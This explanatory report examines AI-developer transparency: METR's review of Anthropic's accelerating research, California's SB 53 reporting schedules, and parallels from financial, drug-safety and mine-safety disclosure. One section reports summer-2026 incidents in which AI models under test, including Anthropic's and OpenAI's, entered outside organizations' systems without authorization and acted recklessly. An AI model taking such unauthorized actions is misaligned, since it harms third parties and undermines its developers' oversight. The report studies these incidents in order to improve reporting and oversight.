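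### How METR investigated

METR's investigation lasted 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms, internal surveys, and data on code and headcount. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to Mowshowitz on thezvi.

Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data, and METR called its source of information "relatively narrow", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. It could draw its own conclusions, but it based them on Anthropic's measurements.

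Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. They also saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but their view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation, and they were not confident in this finding.

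The unreleased models mattered most for judging whether the acceleration would last. After Mythos Preview appeared in April, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had made a single jump or had begun to improve its models faster. If it was a single jump, later models would improve from the new level at the old rate of about 15.5 points a year on Anthropic's capability index, or about 8 points in six months. If the rate had risen to 1.9 times that, they would gain about 15 points in six months.

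By November, Anthropic had three unreleased models, called Models 2, 3 and 4, and had finished training the last of them in September or October. Their scores made a lasting change look more likely.

### What the benchmark index measures

METR's most precise figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the Haiku 5.5 card's figure was lower because that figure left out the newest unreleased models.

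To put many tests on one scale, Epoch's method gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, then finds the values that best fit all the scores. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

On a test with a difficulty of 0, a model with a capability of 0 would score 50%. Models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 would score 73%, 88% and 95%. Equal steps on the index raise the test score by 23 points, then 15, then 7.

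The step from 88% to 95% represents as much progress as the step from 50% to 73% only if the formula is right about how hard the remaining tasks are. If those tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, the index exaggerates recent progress. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty varied across tasks, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

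The comparison also depends on the earlier rate. METR noted that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the old rate was 15.5 points a year and the new one is 1.9 times that, Anthropic now gains about 29.5 points a year. If the normal rate before October 2025 would have been 20 points a year, the true acceleration is a factor of about 1.5.

The index also favors tasks that a computer can grade, and METR did not know how far the gains extended to open-ended work. The index can also miss progress. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on it, about a month of ordinary progress, even though its CoBench score had risen sharply. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had not bothered to give Model 2 many general skills because it was only for internal use.

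### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration in October to Anthropic's use of AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure is a subjective and very uncertain estimate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, according to Brinsa. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that AI had let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration.

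This makes the August and November statements easier to reconcile. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" referred to the effect of AI, while METR's "around twice" referred to the total change in pace. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate. AI would therefore have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 / 1.2), which is still below two.

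That calculation leaves out any help from AI before October 2025. If AI had already sped up research by 15% in the earlier period, its full effect would be a speedup of about 1.9 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The estimates are close enough to two that the choice of baseline could determine whether Anthropic crossed the threshold, and outsiders cannot settle this without the evidence that Anthropic removed.

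### Why staff polls are weak evidence

In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. They gave these estimates by clicking emoji in informal Slack polls.

METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because a person's speed is different from the company's. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may all fail. In May, METR had made similar criticisms of the staff survey in Anthropic's February report.

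People also tend to confuse speed with value. In a separate survey METR (2026) published in May, participants said AI tools had made them about 3 times as fast (the median answer) but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had some reason to think even these answers were too high.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how much a literal fourfold gain would require. AI would have to help the company as much as if its technical staff could work four hours for every hour they now work, including time spent in meetings and thinking. A twelvefold gain would require the equivalent of twelve hours.

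Even an accurate answer would leave the pace of progress uncertain. A twelvefold gain in productivity would speed up progress 1.6 times by the conversion that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, and 2.7 times by Ryan Greenblatt's. The polls are therefore consistent with METR's conclusion, but also with quite different ones.

### Who changed their minds

Anthropic's own leaders seem to have learned little. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with much of what METR concluded. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that the size of the effect was hard to determine. Insiders had already seen the data, and seeing more of it had not removed their uncertainty.

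The reviewers changed their minds most clearly. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment's opening, explains that they had not expected a substantial acceleration because AI progress had depended on ever more computing power and other improvements were getting harder to find. They reasoned that a marked acceleration would probably have required a remarkable increase in something other than computing power. After 11 weeks with the data, most of the team believed that progress had doubled, though some still disagreed. The published report alone might not have persuaded them, because it omits much of what they found most informative.

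Mowshowitz made only minor updates because he had already made major ones. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of just 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An earlier essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, shows how a well-informed outsider could arrive at a figure that low. It estimates that AI had made engineering 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of the work, experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and spending on data.

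A reader who accepted that breakdown would have to revise it a lot to fit METR's figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and only algorithms have sped up, they must be improving 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast as before ((1.9 − 0.2) / 0.8 and (1.9 − 0.4) / 0.6). Someone who had expected 1.2 would learn much more from the report than someone who had already read 1.7 in a system card.

Mowshowitz wrote that the report had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He also thought the report put progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is hard to say how much METR contributed to any forecaster's change of mind in November.

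Other relevant news had also come out since August. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and gave AI's growing ability to build its successors as a main reason. Anthropic published its automation figures the same month. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from those figures, without using METR's results, that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Then came the two system cards and, on October 15, the news that Anthropic had given METR employee-level access (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). That arrangement was separate from the investigation, but it may have made some readers more willing to trust METR.

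### What a conclusion is worth without its evidence

Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information in METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its broad conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

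How much information a reader loses to the redactions depends partly on whether the reader trusts METR. Suppose two readers each start with a 30% chance that Anthropic's progress is at least 1.5 times as fast as before. The first trusts METR, and might think it had an 80% chance of reaching its conclusion if the claim were true and a 10% chance if it were false. That reader ends at 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. The second doubts METR and puts the chance at 40% if the claim were false, so that reader ends at 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or 46%.

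The doubter could also have reached 77% if METR had published its evidence and the doubter had checked it and found it sound. The redactions therefore left the doubter 31 percentage points lower.

METR could be wrong in either direction. It relies on AI companies for access, which could make it reluctant to criticize them. But people who work on AI safety may be quicker than others to see signs of dangerous acceleration. Anthropic also supplied the data shortly before its first sale of shares, when investors might have welcomed evidence of rapid progress. McCandlish's agreement adds less support than it might seem to, because he has the same data and the same interest in the company.

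The redactions also limited what readers who trust METR completely could learn. METR's researchers wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither they nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to fit it together. A reader with the evidence might have weighed it differently, or used it to judge whether other developers were likely to accelerate too. Without it, readers also risk counting the same evidence twice. The Haiku card's 1.7 and METR's 1.9 come from the same index and many of the same models, so the second figure only partly confirms the first.

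Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that the hidden evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence, but METR's remark about several plausible interpretations suggests more caution. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow further progress, so readers cannot check the tentative conclusion on the question that matters most for the next year.

McCandlish said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what was driving the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the company was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

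The safety argument is plausible, since a competitor would find the causes of the acceleration much more useful than its size. But a company that cared only about its commercial lead would have removed the same passages, so the redactions are weak evidence of which reason mattered more. They are also weaker evidence of bad news than a blocked report would be, because Anthropic could hide the reasons for METR's conclusion but could not change "around twice" to "slightly faster".

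Readers who cannot see the evidence could still benefit if a second qualified group saw it. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed and wanted legislators to see the full report. Officials could then have their own experts assess the evidence and compare their conclusions with METR's, while keeping the details from competitors.

### An assessment that no law required

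Anthropic began arranging the investigation earlier in the year because it expected faster progress. The case shows how much a well-placed reviewer can find out, but because no law required the investigation, it can't show that a mandate would produce the same result.

Anthropic had reasons to welcome this review. Its chief executive was arguing that AI research was accelerating dangerously, and METR's findings supported him. A developer that wanted to hide its pace of research would not have invited METR, or might have refused far more of its requests. If the law forced such a developer to accept a review, the reviewer might get less cooperation and learn less. But a company that resists a review may have more to hide, so even limited access could reveal more new information.

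The investigation also covered only Anthropic, so readers still do not know whether OpenAI or Google was accelerating as quickly. METR's conclusion about Anthropic is a poor basis for guessing, because hiring and the company's unusually slow earlier progress may explain part of the change. A mandate that applied to every large developer could show how they compare if it required them all to measure progress against the same earlier period.

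## Fixed schedules and reports triggered by events

Anthropic arranged METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic's research speed, so it also chose the timing. A reporting law can set the timing instead, either by fixing dates in advance or by requiring a report soon after something goes wrong. California's SB 53 does both. Developers must submit summaries of risk from internal use every three months by default, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

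### How long readers wait

Suppose a developer discloses incidents only in a quarterly report, and an incident is equally likely on any day. The delay before readers learn of an incident ranges from about 91 days, if it happens on the first day of the quarter, to almost nothing if it happens on the last. The average is about 46 days. Drafting and legal review add to the delay.

| Schedule | Average wait | Longest wait | Average wait if drafting takes 30 days |
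|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 46 days | 91 days | 76 days |
| Every six months | 91 days | 183 days | 121 days |
| Every year | 183 days | 365 days | 213 days |

Even if quarterly reports took no time to write, only about one incident in six would appear in one within 15 days of happening. Scheduled reports are therefore a poor way to warn people about an emergency.

But the 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers an incident, not when the incident happens. If staff take 90 days to notice a problem, an incident report can arrive 105 days after the event and still be on time. A quarterly report that only listed what staff had already noticed would take even longer, at 166 days on average (90 + 46 + 30). If the law made the developer search its records at the end of every quarter, and the search found everything, the average delay would fall to 76 days (46 + 30). A schedule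 can therefore work better than an incident rule for problems that nobody would otherwise notice, if it requires the company to look for them.

### What a regular series adds

Regular reports can also show a trend. Suppose two developers each have 30 incidents in a year. One has 3, 5, 8 and 14 in successive quarters, while the other has 8, 7, 8 and 7. The quarterly figures show that the first developer has a growing problem, but the yearly totals don't. Butler, Kraft and Weiss, in *The effect of reporting frequency on the timeliness of earnings*, likewise argue that one bad quarter in a company's accounts may be due to a passing shock, while a steady decline suggests something more lasting, and that an annual figure hides the difference.

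The trend in reported incidents is informative only if the developer counts the same things each time. If it starts including attempts that its monitors blocked, the number could double even if the models behave as before. Readers also need to know how much the developer used its models, since twice as many incidents in four times as many runs would be an improvement.

A schedule also makes a lack of reported incidents easier to interpret. If a rule requires reports only after incidents, a developer that reports nothing may have had no incidents, failed to notice them, or decided that they did not qualify. If the developer must publish a number every quarter, even when it is zero, others can later check that number. The developer also cannot delay bad news until journalists are busy with other stories.

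An incident-reporting rule gives companies a reason not to look for problems, as does a duty to publish only existing test results. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, want the law to set minimum requirements for risk assessments. They find periodic reporting increasingly attractive for unreleased models, and note METR's argument that periodic reporting removes the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release.

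### Companies that chose to report more often

In 1950, American law required listed companies to publish accounts only once a year. The SEC, the financial regulator, began requiring half-yearly reports in 1955 and quarterly ones in 1970. Many companies reported more often before they had to, partly because the New York Stock Exchange had been pressing them to report quarterly since the 1920s.

Butler and colleagues collected 28,824 yearly observations of how often companies reported between 1950 and 1973 to test whether frequent reports made earnings timelier, meaning that share prices reflected a year's earnings earlier in the year. They measured how quickly the year's gains would have built up for an investor who knew in advance which companies' earnings would rise or fall the most. A score of 6 means the gains arrived evenly over the 12 months, and a higher score means they came sooner.

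The most revealing comparison covers 180 companies that moved from half-yearly to quarterly reports:

| Why they changed | Companies | Timeliness before | Timeliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| By choice | 98 | 2.29 | 5.87 |
| Because of the SEC's rule | 82 | 7.17 | 7.91 |

The improvement among the volunteers was statistically significant, while the small rise among the others could easily have been chance. Butler and colleagues found little evidence that forcing companies to report more often makes earnings timelier.

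The two groups were very different to begin with, however. News about the volunteers' earnings had been reaching investors late, so they had a lot to gain from reporting more often, which may be why they chose to do it. The companies that held out until the SEC acted already scored above 6, so there was little delay left for quarterly reports to remove. Because of this self-selection, a smaller improvement among the companies that were forced to report would not show that frequent reporting works only for companies that choose it.

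To reduce this problem, Butler and colleagues adjusted for how likely each company was to switch by choice, which they estimated from traits such as its size, debts and share volatility. On a related measure, the volunteers still improved, from 5.36 to 6.38, though the evidence was weaker. The others went from 6.35 to 6.87, which was again not a clear change. The adjustment cannot rule out that the volunteers changed something else at the same time, such as how much they told analysts. The grouping is also imperfect, because it treats every company that switched from 1967 onward as forced, although the rule came three years later. The study chose the earlier date because regulators and the American Stock Exchange were already pushing for quarterly reports.

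The study gives reason to doubt that other AI developers would inform readers as much as Anthropic does if a law made them publish similar risk reports. But AI developers that resist reporting may not resemble the companies that held out until 1970. Investors were already getting those companies' news early from other sources, whereas outsiders have few other ways to learn about a developer's unreleased models. In that respect, a secretive developer is more like the volunteers before they switched, so a mandate could add more information than it did in 1970.

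### Periodic safety reports for medicines

The closest parallel in safety regulation is the Periodic Safety Update Report. A company that sells a medicine in the European Union sends regulators this report at set times, summarizing what it has learned worldwide about the medicine's safety. Regulators also receive individual reports of suspected side effects as they occur.

*The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports* (Ebbers, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2012) examined 70 such reports on medicines made with biotechnology, submitted between July 2008 and June 2010. Regulators concluded that 26 of them (37%) called for a change to the official product information, which tells doctors about a medicine's risks. They did not decide in any case that the risks of a medicine still on sale had come to outweigh its benefits.

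For 45 of the medicines, the researchers could also compare consecutive reports. The earlier reports had raised 106 possible new safety concerns. By the next report, 7 had led to a change in the product information, 55 had led to further questions or monitoring, and 31 needed no more action. Most of the concerns that regulators followed up had therefore not led to a change by then, although some may have done so later.

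These figures don't show how often a periodic report was the first sign of a problem, but a 2010 study cited by Ebbers and colleagues comes closer. In that study, Alvarez and colleagues traced the earliest detection of 64% of selected safety signals (signs of a possible new side effect) to periodic reports. In earlier work, Ebbers and colleagues found that periodic reports had contributed to 38% of regulatory actions taken after approval on a sample of biotechnology medicines.

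These percentages are hard to compare with those for other sources because the sources overlap. A periodic report compiles individual cases, clinical trials and published studies, and half of the periodic reports in the 2012 study contained at least 305 case reports. A doctor may have described each case months earlier, but a pattern may become visible only when the company puts the cases together. The danger would then first appear in the periodic report, even though all the evidence came from other sources.

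A later study, *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*, covers the 300 signals, from all sources, that the EU's medicine safety committee assessed between September 2012 and May 2016. Of the 172 that the researchers could analyze, 101 led to new product information. That is a much higher share than 7 out of 106, but the comparison is biased against periodic reports because the committee had finished assessing its signals, while Ebbers and colleagues followed each concern only as far as the next report.

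Nobody can say how many of these dangers regulators would have found without periodic reports. Ebbers and colleagues point out that the reports are compulsory for every medicine, so there is no control group. They also say that a fixed schedule lets regulators weigh all the evidence but may be too slow for urgent action.

Scheduled reports were most useful for newer medicines. Reports on these led to changes in product information 46% of the time, compared with 15% for medicines on sale for more than ten years. The EU has since stopped routinely requiring reports on generic and well-established medicines. AI developers replace their models within months, so a regulator would never have ten years of experience with one and would have less reason to relax the schedule.

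### How the incidents of summer 2026 became public

In the summer of 2026, several disclosures revealed that AI models being tested had gained access to outside organizations' systems or tried to. The table gives the dates of four of these disclosures.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone discovered it | When it became public | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face's systems | June to July | By July 16 | July 16, without naming OpenAI; July 21, by OpenAI | The victim, then OpenAI's choice |
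| Anthropic's models enter three organizations' systems | From April | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic's choice, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| A fourth Anthropic incident | January | August | September 9 | Anthropic's choice, after it gathered records for METR |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models target outsiders during a British government test | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | By August 4 | The UK's AI Security Institute |

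Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack publicly. It reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). OpenAI's security team had also noticed the activity, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI then chose to identify itself, but Hugging Face was already investigating, so keeping quiet would have been risky. OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26, the same day as a report by METR.

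OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says it began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organizations on July 27. The two it reached had not noticed anything, so they could not have reported the incidents. OpenAI found three more incidents of its own within days of its first announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing*, and Meta disclosed one.

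The British test differed because a government body ran it. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam) reports that the institute tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 unauthorized actions against real targets, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Mission Local reported another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website in May but the public learned of it only months later, from Reuters.

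California's incident rule did not bring any of these cases to light. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the summer's incidents did not trigger it. On August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". The rule covers only incidents that have already caused harm, apart from certain cases of deception by a model. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need the report to find out whether an incident meets such conditions.

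No scheduled report was the first to reveal any of these incidents. Anthropic took recent cybersecurity incidents into account when it raised its risk estimate in its August risk report, but it had already announced its first three incidents two weeks earlier. The report helped readers judge how much the incidents mattered.

### What a deadline or a schedule would have changed

Anthropic published its first three incidents six days after finding the last of them, well within 15 days. Most of the delay came before anyone looked for them. An incident in April had gone unnoticed for about 12 to 16 weeks, and the one in January for at least six months. A stricter deadline for reporting known incidents would not have shortened either period.

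If Anthropic had been required to search its test records every quarter, it might have found the January incident at the end of March, at least four months sooner than it did. That assumes a thorough search, and Anthropic acknowledges that its July review missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, including the one from January. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. SB 53 does not require searches like these.

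For OpenAI, the more important question is what it did with early warnings. Mission Local reports that the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. But the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research covered only June 26 to July 13, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. If OpenAI had been required to publish a report at the end of June that always had to cover unauthorized activity by models under test, it would have had to describe what it had seen or risk making a misleading statement. It might not yet have understood how serious the activity was, but readers would have had a warning roughly two weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure.

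Fast reports can also mislead. On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July, and that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had limited its early analysis. A reader who saw only the July account would have had too favorable a view of the models.

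Arnold and Llerena suggest getting both speed and accuracy by having companies send a short notice while they are still dealing with an incident and a thorough report after resolving it. The UK's institute similarly published an incident report in the summer and a detailed analysis, AISI (2026), on October 23. A law could set a deadline for the second report so that companies could not keep postponing it.

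### California's first annual summary

California's first anonymized summary of critical safety incidents is due in 2027. Since the Office of Emergency Services decided that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, the summary might well list no incidents.

A report of zero reportable incidents would give readers very little information about how many incidents occurred. Suppose a reader thinks 2026 was equally likely to have had 2 or 20 incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and that each had a 1% chance of meeting the legal definition. The chance of a zero is 98% with 2 incidents (0.99²) and 82% with 20 (0.99²⁰), so a zero would lower the reader's estimate of the chance of 20 incidents only from 50% to about 45%. If each incident had a 50% chance of meeting the definition, a zero would practically rule out 20.

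Readers would learn much more from a single reported incident, because it would mean that something worse than the summer's known cases had probably happened, or that a model had deceived its developer in a dangerous way. But only a few companies are large enough to be likely sources, so readers might guess which one was involved. The office may leave out useful details to prevent that.

The summary could be more informative if it showed who sent the reports. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) explains that members of the public can report incidents too. If they reported serious incidents that developers had not, that would suggest the companies were missing problems or concealing them.

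It would also help to know how many quarterly summaries of internal-use risk the office has received, though the law does not require it to publish that number. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local. A count of filings would partly answer that question without revealing their contents.

One year's figures cannot show a trend, and the definition of a reportable incident may soon change. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI called for the state to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are being trained or evaluated, including incidents that could expose another organization's confidential information. If legislators also made such incidents reportable, the total could jump from zero to a dozen even if the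 models had become safer. The office could avoid this confusion by counting incidents under both definitions for at least a year.

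## What reports change when they tell readers nothing new

A reporting rule can make a company safer even if it only requires the company to repeat public facts. The best evidence comes from American mines. Since 2000, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects the mines, has posted its findings on its website, usually within a day. In April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Congress responded by requiring mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include the same safety records in those reports.

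### Mine-safety records

The rule is part of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks and financial markets. Owners must list serious violations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the owner must file a separate notice within four business days.

In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), Christensen, Floyd and colleagues tested whether this repetition made mines safer. A journal published a later version as *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017). They compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not. MSHA inspected both groups and posted their records, but only the first group's records also appeared in financial reports. The analysis of violations covered 2,726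 mines in the first group and 23,533 in the second, from 2002 to 2013.

The estimated effect is the change in injury rates at the reporting mines relative to the change at the others. For example, if rates had fallen by 20% at the reporting mines and 8% at the others, the effect would be a fall of 13%, because 0.80 / 0.92 = 0.87.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| Citations for violations, per hour of inspection | −11% |
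| Injuries causing at least a week's absence, permanent disability or death, per hour worked | −13% |
| Coal produced per hour worked | −7.1% |

Other calculations showed citations falling by 11% to 13% and injuries by 12% to 16%. The lost output cost coal mines about 0.9% of their revenue, assuming wages made up an eighth of revenue. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary of the study, gives 0.9% as the fall in productivity, but the actual fall was larger.

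Citations for less serious violations, which owners did not have to report, also fell. This suggests that inspectors were not simply going easier on mines once serious citations had to appear in financial reports. Christensen and colleagues also checked whether public anger after the disaster had affected companies with public shareholders more than private ones. They looked at a 2006 safety law that followed a similar disaster but applied to all mines. Mines owned by the two kinds of company responded to that law in the same way, and their trends had been similar before 2010.

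Repetition may have mattered because few people used the original records. MSHA's database listed mines one at a time, often under the name of a subsidiary, so adding up a parent company's record took a lot of work. The financial reports gave company-wide totals and reached investors, analysts and journalists who might never have visited MSHA's website. Top managers also had to certify the reports every quarter, which may have made them pay more attention to safety.

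Share prices fit this explanation. Before the rule, they hardly moved in the five trading days after an inspector issued an imminent danger order, although MSHA posted the order online. Once owners also had to file a notice, prices fell by an average of 0.70%. A company's first notice lowered its share price by about 2% over two days, and later ones by about 0.5%. These differences are only weakly significant, but according to Chicago Booth, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much after a notice as after a website posting alone.

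The price falls also show that the records were news to some investors, so the study doesn't test a report that tells nobody anything new. It shows that a fact can be public without reaching the people whose opinion a company cares about. Three-quarters of the companies never filed an imminent danger notice, so reactions to those notices can't account for the whole effect. The quarterly reports, or the wish to avoid a notice, probably mattered too.

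Specialists read AI developers' system cards and MSHA's website, but most investors read neither. If a listed developer also disclosed the safety failures from its system card in its annual report, it might face pressure that the card alone did not create. However, mine owners must report serious violations even if the financial effect is trivial, while companies can usually leave facts that would not matter to an investor out of their annual reports. The mine records also came from government inspectors, whereas AI developers mostly write their own system cards.

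### The first figures on toxic releases

When a report contains facts that nobody had published before, it is much harder to tell why companies changed. A 1986 law created the Toxics Release Inventory, which makes American factories report how much of certain chemicals they release. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that when the first figures came out in 1989, the reporting companies' share prices fell relative to what investors would otherwise have expected.

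The Environmental Protection Agency says that toxic releases fell by about 43% in the inventory's first 11 years. That is far more than the improvement at mines, but it is weaker evidence that reporting works, because there was no earlier record to show how fast releases were already falling. Investors, neighbors and regulators learned the figures just as factories came under public pressure. Some managers may also have seen their own totals for the first time and found cheap ways to cut them.

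*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, questions the common belief that the inventory caused the decline. It notes that the earlier evidence came mainly from share prices. A fall in a polluter's share price shows that investors cared about the figures, but it doesn't show that the company then polluted less.

### Audits and forecasts

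The confirmation hypothesis concerns what companies say before an auditor checks their results, rather than their conduct, which the mining study examined. Ball and colleagues tested it by comparing how much companies spent on audits with how their managers forecast earnings. Companies that spent more on audits issued more forecasts, and their forecasts were more specific, timely and accurate. Investors also reacted more strongly to these forecasts, which suggests that they found them more believable.

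A company that fears lawsuits might both buy a more thorough audit and forecast more carefully, so the two would occur together even if audits did nothing to improve forecasts. Ball and colleagues found that the risk of lawsuits did not explain their results. But companies chose how much to spend on audits, and those with better managers might have had both better audits and better forecasts.

Frankel and colleagues used a more convincing comparison. The audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, so its clients had to find new auditors. The clients issued forecasts more often after switching, as the hypothesis predicts if their new audits were more credible. They may also have wanted to reassure investors who had lost trust in them.

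Nobody has run a similar test on AI developers to see whether their safety claims become more specific and more accurate once they expect an outside review. There are too few developers for a reliable comparison, and those that invite reviewers already publish more than most.

### When everyone knows that everyone knows

A report can also change what people do by showing them what others know. Suppose two pension funds own shares in an AI developer, and each has privately learned that the developer's safeguards failed an important test. If both funds demand an audit, the company agrees and each fund gains $4 million. If only one does, it gets no audit and loses $6 million in other business with the company. A fund will therefore demand an audit only if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do the same, because at 60% the expected gain (0.6 × $4 million) equals the expected loss (0.4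 × $6 million).

Both funds know that the safeguards failed, but if each thinks there is only an even chance that the other knows, neither will act. Even if one fund learns that the other knows, it may not act, because the other might still doubt that the first fund knows and stay silent. A prominent public report removes all these doubts by making the failure common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

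The funds can now act together, although neither has learned anything new about the safeguards. They still might not, because a fund that expects the other to stay silent is safer staying silent too. Two funds could also coordinate by phone, but that would be harder for 50 funds, or for regulators in several countries who each fear being the only one to restrict a model.

A report must be prominent to create common knowledge. California's summaries of internal-use risk are confidential, so they cannot create it among investors or the public. A sentence deep in a long public report may not create it either, because a reader who finds the sentence can't assume that others have. Mine-safety records had the same problem when they were only on MSHA's website. Christensen and colleagues suggest that once the records were in financial reports, it was harder for fund managers to claim they hadn't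 known about unsafe mines.

### Relying too much on a public report

Readers who care what others will do may also give a public report more weight than its accuracy deserves. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modeled people who want to judge a situation correctly but also want their decisions to be close to everyone else's. Each person has some private evidence, and everyone sees the same public report. A person's best decision is:

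decision = (1 − r) × own best estimate + r × the average decision expected from others

The number *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how much it matters to match other people. Since everyone has seen the report, it is the best clue to what others will do. If the report has precision α (1 divided by the variance of its error) and the private evidence has precision β, the weight on the report is:

weight on the report = α / (α + β × (1 − r))

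For example, suppose a developer reports a 2% yearly chance of a serious accident, while an insurer's own tests suggest 10%. If the two sources are equally precise, the insurer's best estimate is 6%. But if *r* is 0.8, the insurer gives the report a weight of 1 / 1.2, or 83%, and sets its prices as though the chance were about 3.3%. It still believes the chance is 6%, but it expects competitors to set prices close to what the report's figure implies.

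In this model, a report can make decisions worse on average. The table shows what happens when *r* is 0.8:

| Report's precision, compared with private evidence | Weight justified by accuracy alone | Weight people actually give it | Average squared error of decisions (no report = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 17% | 50% | 1.50 |
| Three-fifths | 38% | 75% | 1.00 |
| Equal | 50% | 83% | 0.72 |
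| Double | 67% | 91% | 0.42 |

The economist Lars Svensson replied, in a paper also called *Social Value of Public Information*, that the model supports transparency except in very special circumstances. As the table shows, the report does harm only if it is much less precise than what readers already know and readers care a lot about matching one another. If *r* were 0.5 or less, even an imprecise report would not make decisions worse than having no report.

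Outsiders rarely have better evidence than a developer about its unreleased models, so the warning probably applies more to released ones. It also applies more to insurers copying each other's prices than to regulators acting together, because Morris and Shin assume that matching others brings society no benefit.

### What has changed at AI developers

Christensen and colleagues measured how reporting affected safety in mines, but researchers have not done the same for AI developers. The evidence on AI developers consists of individual cases, and in most of them something other than the report could have caused the change.

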